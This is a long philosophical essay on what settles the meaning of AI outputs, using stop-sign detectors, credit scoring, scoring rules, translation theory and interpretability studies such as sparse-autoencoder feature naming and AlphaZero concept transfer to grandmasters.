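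Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, instead denies that a model needs a mind for its words to have meaning, since they can get their meaning from the language that existed before the model. Grindrod also explains that current language models represent a word differently depending on the words around it, so "bank" has one internal representation in a text about rivers and another in a text about money. This difference could play part of the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye give to intentions, though it does not amount to an intention to communicate something.

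### Could the output just be evidence?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from outputs that mean nothing. One might therefore do without content altogether. Cappelen and Dever call this position "No-Content-Just-Evidence" and say that Alfred, an imaginary AI engineer in their book, could have defended it instead. On this view, a detector's blinking light is evidence of a stop sign, as smoke is evidence of fire, but it has no content. Alfred himself says that all he wants from a pedestrian detector is for the driver to change course when it beeps.

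The view works well for simple cases. Suppose a light blinks for 98 per cent of scenes with a stop sign and 1 per cent of scenes without one. If one scene in 50 has a stop sign, out of 5,000 scenes the light will blink for 98 of the 100 with a sign and 49 of the 4,900 without. When the light blinks, the probability of a stop sign is therefore 98 / 147, or about 67 per cent. A driver can act on that figure without asking what the light means.

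Cappelen and Dever reply by raising their doubt about property S. Engineers can largely answer that doubt for familiar roads by testing the detector there. Cappelen and Dever admit that their reply isn't conclusive, but they conjecture that a full theory of when outputs are reliable evidence would be close to a theory of content.

The light example counts against that conjecture. If half of all scenes had stop signs, the same blink would make the probability 99 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on where the car is, but the light's meaning, if it has one, presumably doesn't. And if the detector broke and blinked at random, a blink would no longer be evidence of anything, though a driver could still complain that it was false. A defender of the evidence view can call the blink misleading instead of false. For a single-purpose classifier, that change may make very little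 difference, because engineers can measure how often the output matches labels that people understand.

The view is harder to maintain for a general model, which can produce entirely new sentences. A new sentence has no record of being right or wrong, so a reader has to know what it means before treating it as evidence of anything. The reader could interpret it as ordinary English and rely on the model's record with other sentences read the same way. But then the evidence still depends on content, even if the content belongs to English and not to the model.

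## What settles which property an output stands for?

If a stop-sign detector's "yes" means anything, it means that the scene in front of the camera has some property. Several properties would fit the detector's record on ordinary roads almost equally well.

### Four candidates

The obvious candidate for what the detector's "yes" stands for is the property of containing a stop sign. The designers want this because, as Dever and Cappelen put it, people build such systems to answer questions they have already framed in human terms. But the "yes" might instead stand for property S, the pixel pattern that makes the detector respond, or for whatever the people who labelled the training photographs had in mind. Or it might stand for what the system's function requires, which in a car could be a sign that the car has to obey.

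In an invented example, the labellers worked quickly and marked anything that looked to them like a stop sign.

| Scene | Contains a stop sign | Has property S | Looks like a stop sign to the labellers | Shows a sign the car must obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign at a junction | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stop sign with stickers on it | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Replica on a café wall | no | yes | yes | no |
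| Real stop sign on the back of a lorry | yes | yes | yes | no |

The detector answers "yes" to everything except the sign with stickers. If its answers are about S, all four are correct. If they are about stop signs, it is wrong about the sign with stickers and the replica. If they are about signs the car must obey, it is wrong about the lorry as well. The detector's behaviour is the same whichever of these interpretations is right, so it can't show which one is.

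### Names and money

Cappelen and Dever look for the answer outside the detector, comparing meaning with the value of money. A banknote's value depends on who issued it and what people will give in exchange for it. Analysing its paper and ink therefore wouldn't reveal what it is worth, and even a perfect forgery would be worth nothing. If meaning is similar, examining a network's units won't by itself reveal what its output stands for.

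Their model is Kripke's chain of uses, which begins when someone gives a thing a name. Each later speaker intends to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Kripke extended this account to words for kinds of things. People called certain samples "gold" long before they knew anything about atoms, and the word applied to whatever was the same metal as those samples, so iron pyrites was never gold, even though many prospectors thought it was.

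The labelled photographs in a training set look rather like the samples of gold. But Kripke's chains depend on speakers who intend to follow earlier usage, and a detector has no intentions. Ostertag (2025), in *LMs and Externalism*, describes two ways around this problem for language models. The models may have suitable intentions after all, or Kripke may have been wrong to think that referring requires deference to a community. In either case, Ostertag sees no remaining obstacle to saying that the models' words refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think that meaning requires intentions, reject the appeal to deference.

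### Anchoring an output by training

Cappelen and Dever take the second way, and hold that training does for AI systems what intentions do for people. Human assessors code each training case for some property, such as being high-risk. In Cappelen and Dever's view, training a network to match these codes makes its output stand for that property. The output of SmartCredit, the program that turned down Lucie's mortgage, is therefore about credit risk, whether or not the program intends it to be. The proposal also explains why a program for examining moles remains a medical program when a perverse programmer makes it print murder verdicts.

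Anchoring gives a reason to think the output stands for stop signs rather than S. The network may respond to S, but nobody labelled a photograph for S, and most labellers have never heard of it.

Contact with samples isn't enough to settle which property an output stands for. Every photograph of a stop sign also shows a road sign, a manufactured object and something red, just as every sample of gold is also a sample of metal. Something has to select one of these properties, and the best candidate is the labellers' understanding of the task. If someone asked them to mark stop signs, their label means "stop sign", because that is what those words mean in English.

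This makes it less plausible that the output stands for whatever the labellers believe is a stop sign, rather than for actual stop signs. A labeller who believes that café replicas count as stop signs is still trying to mark stop signs but makes a mistake, much as Burge's patient has a false belief about arthritis. If the instructions had said to mark anything that looks like a stop sign, the detector would be right about the replica, even with exactly the same weights.

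Externalism of this kind also depends on how people treat the output. Dever and Cappelen point out that Kripke's view fits human names partly because speakers care where a name came from. If people ignored a name's history and went by the descriptions they associated with it, a different account would be true of their language. Engineers who see a detector miss a stop sign with stickers on it usually call this an error and add the picture to the training set, labelled "stop sign". They are judging the output by whether it correctly identifies stop signs, not S.

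### Wrong labels and invented borrowers

Cappelen and Dever consider how coding errors affect the anchor. Suppose assessors coded 10,000 credit files and wrongly marked three borrowers as high-risk. The property of being high-risk then matches 9,997 of the codes, while the property of being either high-risk or one of those three people matches all 10,000.

If an output stands for whichever property best fits the codes, SmartCredit's "high-risk" stands for the second property, and the program is correct when it applies the term to those three borrowers. This "best-fit" version of anchoring can't be right, because it makes every mistake in the training data part of the meaning. On a "coding-for" version, the output stands for the property the assessors were trying to record, so the three codes are errors, and SmartCredit repeats them if it has learned them.

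The difference matters more when the errors form a pattern. Suppose the assessors marked everyone in one district as high-risk, although people there repay their loans as reliably as anyone else. On the best-fit version, "high-risk" would come to mean "high-risk or living in that district". A resident whom the program rejected could then complain that the bank was unfair, but not that the program's output was false. On the coding-for version, the resident could make both complaints.

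It can also show that users have misread an output. On this version, the scores from the hospital program that learned to predict patients' costs stood for costs, and the hospitals were wrong to treat them as a measure of illness. If the system's function settles what the scores stood for, they instead stood for the need for care and were often false. Since the designers chose costs deliberately, it seems more accurate to say that the hospitals misread the scores than that the scores were false.

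Engineers sometimes add invented cases to a training set. An invented credit file has no borrower, so there is no fact about risk for its code to match. Similarly, a detector could learn entirely from computer-drawn streets, which contain no stop signs, only pictures of them. These cases are a problem for the best-fit version, which requires facts for the codes to fit. But children can learn what stop signs are from a picture book, and a detector should be able to do the same. The coding-for version allows this, because an artist who draws a stop sign and labels it "stop sign" is coding for stop signs.

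A defender of best fit could ask what would be true if the invented case were real. The answer is clear for the drawing, because a real object like that at a junction would be a stop sign. It is unclear for the credit file, because many people could have the same income and late payments, and some would be much safer borrowers than others. Two assessors could code the invented file differently without either being wrong about a real person.

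### Can the scoring rule change the content?

A scoring rule is the formula that determines the penalty for each answer during training. Cappelen and Dever suggest that different rules could give outputs different contents. They compare two. The Brier rule squares the difference between the probability given to each category and the correct value, which is 1 for the true category and 0 for the other, and adds the squares. The log rule is the negative logarithm from the stop-sign network's training, here to base 10. If the borrower really is high-risk and the network gives "high-risk" a probability of p, then

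Brier penalty = (1 − p)² + (1 − p)² = 2(1 − p)²

log penalty = −log₁₀ p

| Probability of "high-risk" | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.996002 | 3 |

(The book's formula has only one term per case, which would give 0.9801 for a probability of 0.01, but its figures include both terms.) When the probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty hardly changes, because it cannot exceed 2. The log penalty rises by half and has no upper limit. Training with the log rule therefore pushes a network much more strongly away from being confidently wrong.

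Yet both rules reward the same final answer. Suppose that a share q of the borrowers with a certain record are high-risk, and that the network gives each of them a probability of p. The average penalties are

Brier: 2q(1 − p)² + 2(1 − q)p²

log: −q log₁₀ p − (1 − q) log₁₀(1 − p)

The slope of the first penalty is 4(p − q), and the slope of the second is a positive constant times (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). Both slopes are negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so both penalties are lowest when p equals q. If 20 per cent of these borrowers are high-risk, either rule will push the network's output towards 0.2. A network flexible enough to learn the true proportion for every kind of record would end up with the same outputs under either rule.

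The rules can lead to different results only if the network can't fit the data that well. For example, a very limited network might be able to settle into only two patterns. In the first, it gives the correct category a probability of 0.8 for each of 100 borrowers. In the second, it gives the correct category a probability of 0.95 for 97 of them and 0.001 for the other three.

| | Cautious pattern | Bold pattern |
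|---|---|---|
| Total Brier penalty | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Total log penalty | 9.7 | 11.2 |

The Brier rule favours the bold pattern and the log rule favours the cautious one, so the choice of rule determines how the network treats three borrowers.

Even here, it's hard to see why the two networks' "high-risk" outputs should stand for different properties. The networks learned from the same codes, and we naturally describe the bold one as making three bad mistakes. If its output stood for a property of its own that fit all its answers, we couldn't call any of them mistakes. The scoring rule affects which errors a network makes and may well affect its property S, but what counts as an error seems to depend on what people coded for.

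A scoring rule could have more influence if interpreters used it after training to find which property the network's probabilities fit best. The probabilities might be slightly off from one property for many borrowers and far off from another for a few, and the best fit could then depend on which of the two rules they used. But this is best fit again, with the network's answers in place of the assessors' codes, and it would likewise let mistakes help determine what an output stands for.

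### Whose knowledge counts?

When several accounts of content remain possible, Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the one that gives the interpreter the most knowledge. They adapt this from Timothy Williamson, who proposed that the right interpretation of a speaker is the one on which the speaker knows the most. A credit program may know nothing, and banks use it for what they can learn from it, so the interpretation should maximise the banks' knowledge rather than the program's.

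This gives another reason to reject S. If the detector's "yes" meant that S was present, it would nearly always be true. But Cappelen and Dever think that no human mind could grasp S, and if they're right, a driver couldn't come to know that S was present. If the "yes" means "stop sign", it will sometimes be false, but a driver can usually learn from it.

The principle is less plausible when it is used to choose between closely related contents. Cappelen and Dever use the example of a bitcoin speculator. Suppose the speculator has staked a fortune on whether a borrower's chance of defaulting is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, a difference that may not matter to a mortgage lender. The difference is large under the log rule but almost negligible under the Brier rule. An account of content based on the log rule might therefore give the speculator more of the knowledge that matters for the speculator's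 plan, and the principle would support using that account for the speculator but not for the lender.

It would follow that the same number could mean different things to two people reading it together. Its meaning could also change if the lender took up speculation. Lucie has to interpret her score too, and her plans differ from the other two readers' plans. If she disputed the score, she and the bank might be disagreeing about different things.

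Some dependence on plans is harmless. "High-risk" is a vague term, and a pension fund may apply it to borrowers whom a venture capitalist would call safe. If they each state their standard, they can still agree about the facts. But a baker and a nurse who read 38 degrees on the same thermometer get the same information, although only the nurse may need to worry about a few tenths of a degree. The speculator seems to be in the nurse's position. Someone with so much at stake needs a more accurate output, or more evidence that it is accurate, but neither changes what the output means.

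Cappelen and Dever could limit the principle to the users the designers built the system for. This would make the meaning stable, but it would then depend heavily on the system's intended function and hardly at all on what a given reader of the output knows.

The principle may also leave some outputs without meaning. In *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, Kim (2024) argues that if this theory is correct, the outputs of language models currently mean nothing. Kim's main example is GPT-4, and the conclusion may not hold for the much stronger models that have since replaced it. But it would be odd if a model's sentences gained or lost meaning as its users became more or less able to learn from them. An unreliable witness's statements are false or doubtful, but they still have meaning.

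The book does not claim to settle such details. Nikhil Mahant, reviewing it in *Philosophical Quarterly*, says it offers high-level observations about how an account of AI content should proceed. He also notes that it starts from the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human ones, a premise that someone who treats the outputs as mere evidence need not accept.

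### Outputs that nobody coded

Anchoring works best for a classifier, whose few outputs each have a label. A language model learns mainly by predicting text, and nobody has hand-coded cases for most of the sentences it produces. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain how even a new sentence could inherit its meaning from the human writing a model learned from. The model would then pass on meaning much as a library or photocopier does. They think this view has trouble with cases where a model seems to refer to something new, because there is no earlier human use to inherit.

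Dever and Cappelen raise the possibility that GPT-3's training data, which included a huge archive of web pages called the Common Crawl, might help determine what the model's "snow is white" means through the way the archive selects and stores text. This would be an example of an alien metasemantics, in which outputs get their content differently from human language. They add that an alien metasemantics could still produce familiar contents, and vice versa.

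### Looking inside the network

Many researchers would rather find out what a network represents by studying the network itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks whether the content of an internal state depends on its relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other internal states. Anchoring emphasises the relation to training examples. Someone who emphasises the other relations might object that training is over once the network is in use, and that what it represents now should depend on what it does now.

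Philosophers once asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a stranger called Karl could work out what he believes and wants. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets out a programme for answering the same question about an AI system, given its structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history. An interpreter is better placed with an AI system than with Karl, because engineers can record nearly everything that happens in a network.

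One of Chalmers's examples is a network that Kenneth Li and others trained on the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they changed the activity that corresponded to a black piece on one square so that it corresponded to a white piece, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is good evidence that the activity represents the board, even though nobody labelled the squares during training.

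But the researchers had to know where the pieces were before they could learn to read the activity. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why this outside knowledge is necessary. A pattern of connections that follows the rules of logic could belong to a system that represents statements or to an electrical panel, and the pattern alone doesn't determine which. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026), which formally describes what happens inside language models, likewise accepts that such a description doesn't explain why one referent is the correct one.

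The difficulty also arises for single features. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Chalmers points out that other bridges can activate the feature too. This raises Fodor's problem again, because the feature might represent the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes misfire, or it might represent bridges of a certain sort and be correct each time.

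Some internalists deny that meaning requires links with the world. On the views Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe, a word gets its meaning from a concept's role in a person's reasoning and action. Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models* gives an internalist reply to the argument that externalism lets language models' words refer. Even if internalism is right about language, it does little to settle which property a stop-sign detector's output stands for, because the detector does no reasoning in which a concept could play a role.

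Chalmers allows an interpreter to include facts about the environment, as externalists do, or to look for "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the system. The narrow content of a person's thought about water might be something like "the clear liquid around here". A detector's narrow content could be close to "something with this look", while its wide content, which also depends on its surroundings and history, is "stop sign". An engineer needs the narrow content, or just a description of S, to predict how the detector will respond to a sign with stickers on it, and the wide content to judge whether that response is right.

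### One meaning, different abilities

If training determines what an output stands for, "yes" can mean the same thing in two systems with very different abilities. The detector that blinks at red objects and the one that counts edges were trained on the same four photographs, which people had coded for stop signs. On the version of this view in which an output stands for whatever property people coded the training examples for, a blink from either detector means "stop sign". When the first detector blinks at a red balloon, its output is therefore false, even though it is doing what it learned to do in training.

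Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that networks may use both human and non-human concepts to make predictions. If a stop-sign detector contained only non-human concepts, its "yes" could still mean "stop sign", because that meaning depends on what people coded the output to stand for, not on how the network reaches its answer.

The detector must still have some ability to detect stop signs, or a light that blinked at random would also mean "stop sign". It seems reasonable to require that training made the output at least roughly match the codes. But a pigeon could meet that requirement, and so could a network that relies on pixel patterns no driver has ever noticed.

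## How far do shared abilities help us interpret an AI system?

If training determines what an output stands for, someone who knows how the training went can easily interpret it. For example, a bank can ask its assessors what they were coding for. But someone who has no record of the training, or who wants to understand a network's intermediate layers, has to start from what the system does.

### Why interpreters need common ground

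The American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a local says "gavagai". The linguist will probably write down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since these are present whenever a rabbit is. As Dolan (1967) explains, Quine accepted that evidence limits translation but denied that it ever leaves only one correct translation.

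The linguist can make progress only because the local speaker finds the same things similar. If the local grouped this rabbit with clouds and wet leaves rather than with other rabbits, hearing "gavagai" once would give the linguist no clue about when to expect it again. Quine thought that a child learning "yellow" from a few samples also depends on shared standards of similarity, and that natural selection had given people roughly the same standards. A neural network gets its standards from training, and in the odd-one-out experiments many networks grouped things differently from people.

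Davidson thought that interpretation also requires an object that two creatures respond to in similar ways. Suppose a child says "table" whenever there is a table in the room. The child could be responding to the table, to the light reaching the child's eyes or to activity in the optic nerve, since all three occur together. An adult takes the word to be about the table because the adult also responds to tables, and not to the child's optic nerve, so the table is the cause that their responses share.

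The same reasoning can apply to a driver and a stop-sign detector. The driver doesn't respond to property S, so the cause their responses share is the sign. This is a reason to think the detector's "yes" is about signs, and it comes from a shared ability, as Dever and Cappelen would like. But it is weaker where their responses differ, as they do for a sign with stickers on it. Davidson also required the two creatures to respond to each other, as a child does when an adult corrects it. Human labels change the detector's weights during training, but once the detector is in a car, nothing the driver says affects it.

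Wittgenstein's remark about the lion suggests that even shared abilities would not be enough without a shared form of life. Dever and Cappelen say they don't quite know what a form of life is, but they offer their own version of the idea. They say that if two kinds of creature live in similar ways, their contents will have similar theoretical roles, which an interpreter can use as a guide.

### From a shared ability to an interpretation

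Some hope to interpret an AI system by starting from the abilities it shares with us. Those abilities suggest that content plays a familiar role in the system, and that role indicates which facts about the system determine its contents. From those facts, we could work out how to match its contents to ours, or how people could learn them.

Interpreting an AI system through shared abilities could fail at the start, because telling things apart is only a small part of what gives human contents their role. People use contents to explain one another's actions, judge whether someone is being reasonable and change each other's minds. A stop-sign detector does nothing that calls for such explanations or judgements. Dever and Cappelen reply that interpreters can make the role more general. For example, if knowledge is part of the role but AI systems can't know anything, there may be a broader state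 of tracking evidence, of which knowledge is the human form. If that fails too, they would look for common ground at a more general level still, and they see no limit to how far this could go. Eklund objects that such a hierarchy of levels seems to imply an endless chain of dependence, in which something determines what words mean, something else determines that it does so, and so on. Many philosophers think such chains are impossible.

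Dever and Cappelen illustrate the step from a role to the facts that fix content by imagining an obscure AI system that helps to guide the world economy. Someone suggests that its outputs stand for probability distributions over strategies in certain games. This would be true because the system plays simulated games, by itself and with other systems, and because stock market indices typically react to its outputs in certain ways. These facts plausibly fix content, and not something else, because they help us understand the system as something to assess by how well it guides the economy. But this works only because people already know the system's purpose, and one purpose may suit several interpretations. For example, a car's braking system can use "stop sign" and "sign the car must obey" almost equally well.

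The last step can fail because someone may know what determines a content without knowing what the content is. A historian might know that a name in an old manuscript refers to the person at the start of a chain of uses, but not know who that was. The inference is safest for a stop-sign detector, but it is hardly needed there because the labels are in English. It would be much more useful for a system that learned without human labels, but we have less reason to expect such a system's contents to match ours.

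### Contents that people lack

Dever and Cappelen describe a community where people are dying younger and nobody can work out why. Researchers feed an AI system medical records, weather patterns, court rulings, social media activity and GPS traffic data. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some instances of it: several hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor could be a known disease, or one that nobody has named, in which case people need only a new word. Or it could fit our categories so badly that nobody can tell what sort of thing to look for.

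Even then, people would know that the system is sorting things by whether they have the factor, and they might learn the category from enough instances. They might not understand even this much about an AI system that makes maps. If it can redesign its own methods, it might adopt a geometry in which the ordinary rules for distances fail, mix spatial relations with political ones, and use symbols that have meaning only in combination. People might not recognise the results as maps.

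AI systems fundamentally different from humans could still have familiar kinds of abilities, such as finding patterns behind early deaths, as epidemiologists do, or drawing maps, as people have done for thousands of years. But sharing a general kind of ability doesn't ensure that two systems will arrive at the same categories or conventions. Humans and AI systems can also share a category without sharing the ability to detect it. For example, some neural networks can tell a patient's sex from an image of the retina, which people ordinarily can't do.

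A follower of Quine and Davidson might object that an interpreter can always produce some translation, so no content is alien. Dever and Cappelen reply that people might see that a system is classifying things intelligently but have no category of their own that matches its classification. They also reply that Quine and Davidson's method works out what speakers mean together with what they believe, want or know, so it may not work on a system without such states. They add that people might still be able to interpret the system through its relation to human desires, since people built it to serve those desires.

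### How different could a language be?

The factor in the data-mining example is alien in a weak sense. Eklund compares it to Goodman's "grue", which applies to some things and not to others, like any ordinary predicate. He reserves "alien" for differences in structure. In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) calls a language alien if it has kinds of expression that no familiar language has, and thoroughly alien if its sentences consist only of such expressions. The categories of noun, verb and adjective would be useless for describing a thoroughly alien language.

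Such a language is hard to illustrate. The words in "mortal senile wise" are all of the same type, and no ordinary English sentence is built like that. But speakers could agree that it means that something is mortal, senile and wise, in which case it only looks alien. Eklund calls this the disguise objection. Explaining a supposedly alien sentence in English makes it seem to be a familiar sentence in disguise, while explaining it in alien symbols leaves the listener wondering whether the symbols mean anything. He thinks this shows that the existence of alien languages is difficult to prove by example, not that they are impossible. An interpreter of a real AI system would face the same difficulty.

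A language could also differ by lacking truth conditions, which are what the world has to be like for a sentence to be true. Dever and Cappelen suggest that GPT-3's outputs, if they mean anything, might express complex constraints on probabilities instead. Their resemblance to English would not rule this out.

Eklund also considers the possibility that, if Dupre is right that deep-learning systems reproduce human performance without human competence, the English sentences they produce might have a different underlying structure from ours. Eklund stresses that this is speculation, and that it may well be most reasonable to think the sentences mean what they would mean if a person produced them. The possibility is more serious for a language that AI systems develop on their own. It matters little for a stop-sign detector, because a single "yes" or "no" has almost no structure that could be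 alien. If the content of that answer is alien, it will be because the answer stands for something like S.

### Bridging, and the names of features

Dever and Cappelen propose two ways of dealing with alien content. One is bridging, in which the interpreter finds a human content that corresponds well enough to the alien content. A description of a painting, for example, captures only part of what the painting shows. Even contents with nothing in common may play corresponding roles. Someone who says "ouch" expresses pain without reporting anything, but a listener can treat it as "I am in pain" and understand the speaker quite well.

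Researchers try to give English names to the features inside a vision network. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so they commonly train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the vision network's activity as a longer list of features. Ideally, only a few of these features are active for any one image, and each stands for one thing that people can name.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether such names predict what the features do. They divided each image into 16 patches and used an AI model to describe each patch in words. They then gave a language model the descriptions for five images that strongly activated a feature, along with the feature's activity in each patch, and had it generate an explanation of what the feature stood for. The language model used this explanation to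 predict the feature's activity in ten other images, five of which strongly activated the feature. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection. Even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in activity. Some features did much better, with the language model scoring 0.66 on a simplified scale for a feature it linked to branches and 0.88 for one it linked to water. People who did the same task averaged 0.51 and 0.63, so the low scores don't seem to come from using a language model in place of a person. But describing patches in words loses visual detail, which may be why some features scored badly. Most of the usual measures of interpretability did not agree with this score or with one another.

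A name can also fit a feature's activity for the wrong reason, as when a feature named "stop sign" responds to junctions. One way to check is to edit the sign out of a picture and see whether the feature stays active. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They took labels that people had given to photographs of birds and everyday scenes, and matched each label to up to three features. They then used an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as making a bird's plain breast spotted or removing an umbrella from a street.

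The features always matched the labels much less well than a simple classifier trained to read the same labels from the network's activity, so the network had more of the information than the features captured. Giving one type of autoencoder more features improved the match to the bird labels, but the matched features responded much less reliably to the edits. Better matches generally went with better responses to the edits on the bird pictures, but there was little or no such relationship on the everyday scenes, so a good match there did not guarantee that the name was right.

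It is difficult to check whether a feature has been named correctly. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), most of the measures in use fail at least one of two simple tests. A measure should prefer the correct set of labels to a set with some labels missing, and to a set with extra labels added at random. A measure that fails the second test might accept "road sign" as the name of a feature that responds only to stop signs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) warns that online workers who judge descriptions may favour simple ones over ones that require expert knowledge. If so, their judgements will make features seem more familiar than they are.

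*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports that a unit's name fits better when the model proposing it is given contrasting examples as well as the images that activate the unit. Researchers can also generate new pictures from a name and check whether the unit responds to them, as in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025).

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reports a similar test on the brains of monkeys. Researchers described in words what individual visual neurons respond to, generated pictures from the descriptions and adjusted the pictures' position and size. For 96 per cent of the neurons in V4, an intermediate stage of the visual system, the best picture produced a response above the 95th percentile. Random pictures with the same adjustments did this for 9 per cent. This test was easier to pass than Chiaburu and colleagues' test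 of names for network features, where the names did worse. It required only one picture to excite the neuron, whereas the names had to predict how active a feature would be across many patches.

### Integration, and learning a new concept

The other way to deal with alien content is integration, in which people acquire the content themselves. The simplest way to begin is to coin a word. Dever and Cappelen use "gloobish" for the feature that an AI system picks out when its red light flashes, but they point out that the word could work in two ways.

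A word we use to interpret an AI system could be short for "has the feature that the system picks out", much as someone might say "the colour of my neighbour's door" without knowing what colour it is. If the neighbour paints the door a different colour, the phrase then refers to that colour. Dever and Cappelen call this semantic deference. It is easy to achieve, but people gain almost nothing from it, because they can use the word without having any idea what the feature is.

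Under metasemantic deference, "gloobish" would stand for the feature itself, as "green" stands for a colour whatever happens to the door. The system would be the reason the word has its meaning but would not be part of that meaning. If engineers later retrained the system to pick out something else, "gloobish" would still stand for the original feature. Integration needs this kind of deference, which is harder to achieve. Deferring to someone may involve respecting them and thinking that they know more, and an AI system may be unable to know anything. How people could join in depends on what fixes the system's contents. If causal contact with other users fixes them, people may only have to interact with the system for a while. If fixing them takes a convention of truthfulness and mutual trust, people may be unable to join in, because the system may be unable to take part in conventions.

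In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) also call for new words, both for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. As a demonstration, they gave a language model new words that controlled the length and variety of its answers. People already understand length and variety, so the demonstration doesn't show that a new word can teach people a concept they lack.

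Chess provides a better test. The program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. The overlap may be smaller in the layers that matter most for strong play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers that drive its best play.

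Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations from a position. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and some worse ones, and searched for a pattern of activity, involving as few units as possible, that was stronger throughout the preferred one. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept. As examples of the concept, they used other positions where the pattern distinguished the better continuation from the worse.

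Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate was useful by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checking whether that version then chose better moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also removed 27.1 per cent of the rest as already known, because AlphaZero's games did not account for these patterns consistently better than human games did.

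Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
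| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47 per cent afterwards. They improved on eight of the concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn. It then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster at first solved none of the four puzzles for this concept, but later solved two of the four new ones.

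The grandmasters' improvement might not come from learning the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, the chosen examples worked better than random positions from AlphaZero's games. They did not make this comparison with the grandmasters, and there were too few grandmasters to draw firm conclusions.

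If the grandmasters learned only to guess what AlphaZero would play, they were like someone who knows "gloobish" only as a name for whatever the system picks out. One grandmaster's comments suggest a better understanding. This player explained that a quiet queen move kept a knight off an important square, protected a pawn and prepared for a later pawn advance, which the player called "not natural". But these are familiar chess ideas in an unusual combination, so the explanation is a kind of bridging. Schut and colleagues couldn't say exactly what the examples of this concept had in common either.

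The grandmasters also shared much more with AlphaZero than an ability to tell good positions from bad ones. They played by the same rules, had the same aim and could test an unfamiliar idea by playing it out on the board. Doctors trying to learn what some patients, a flock of birds and a spell of high pressure have in common would have no similar way to test their ideas.
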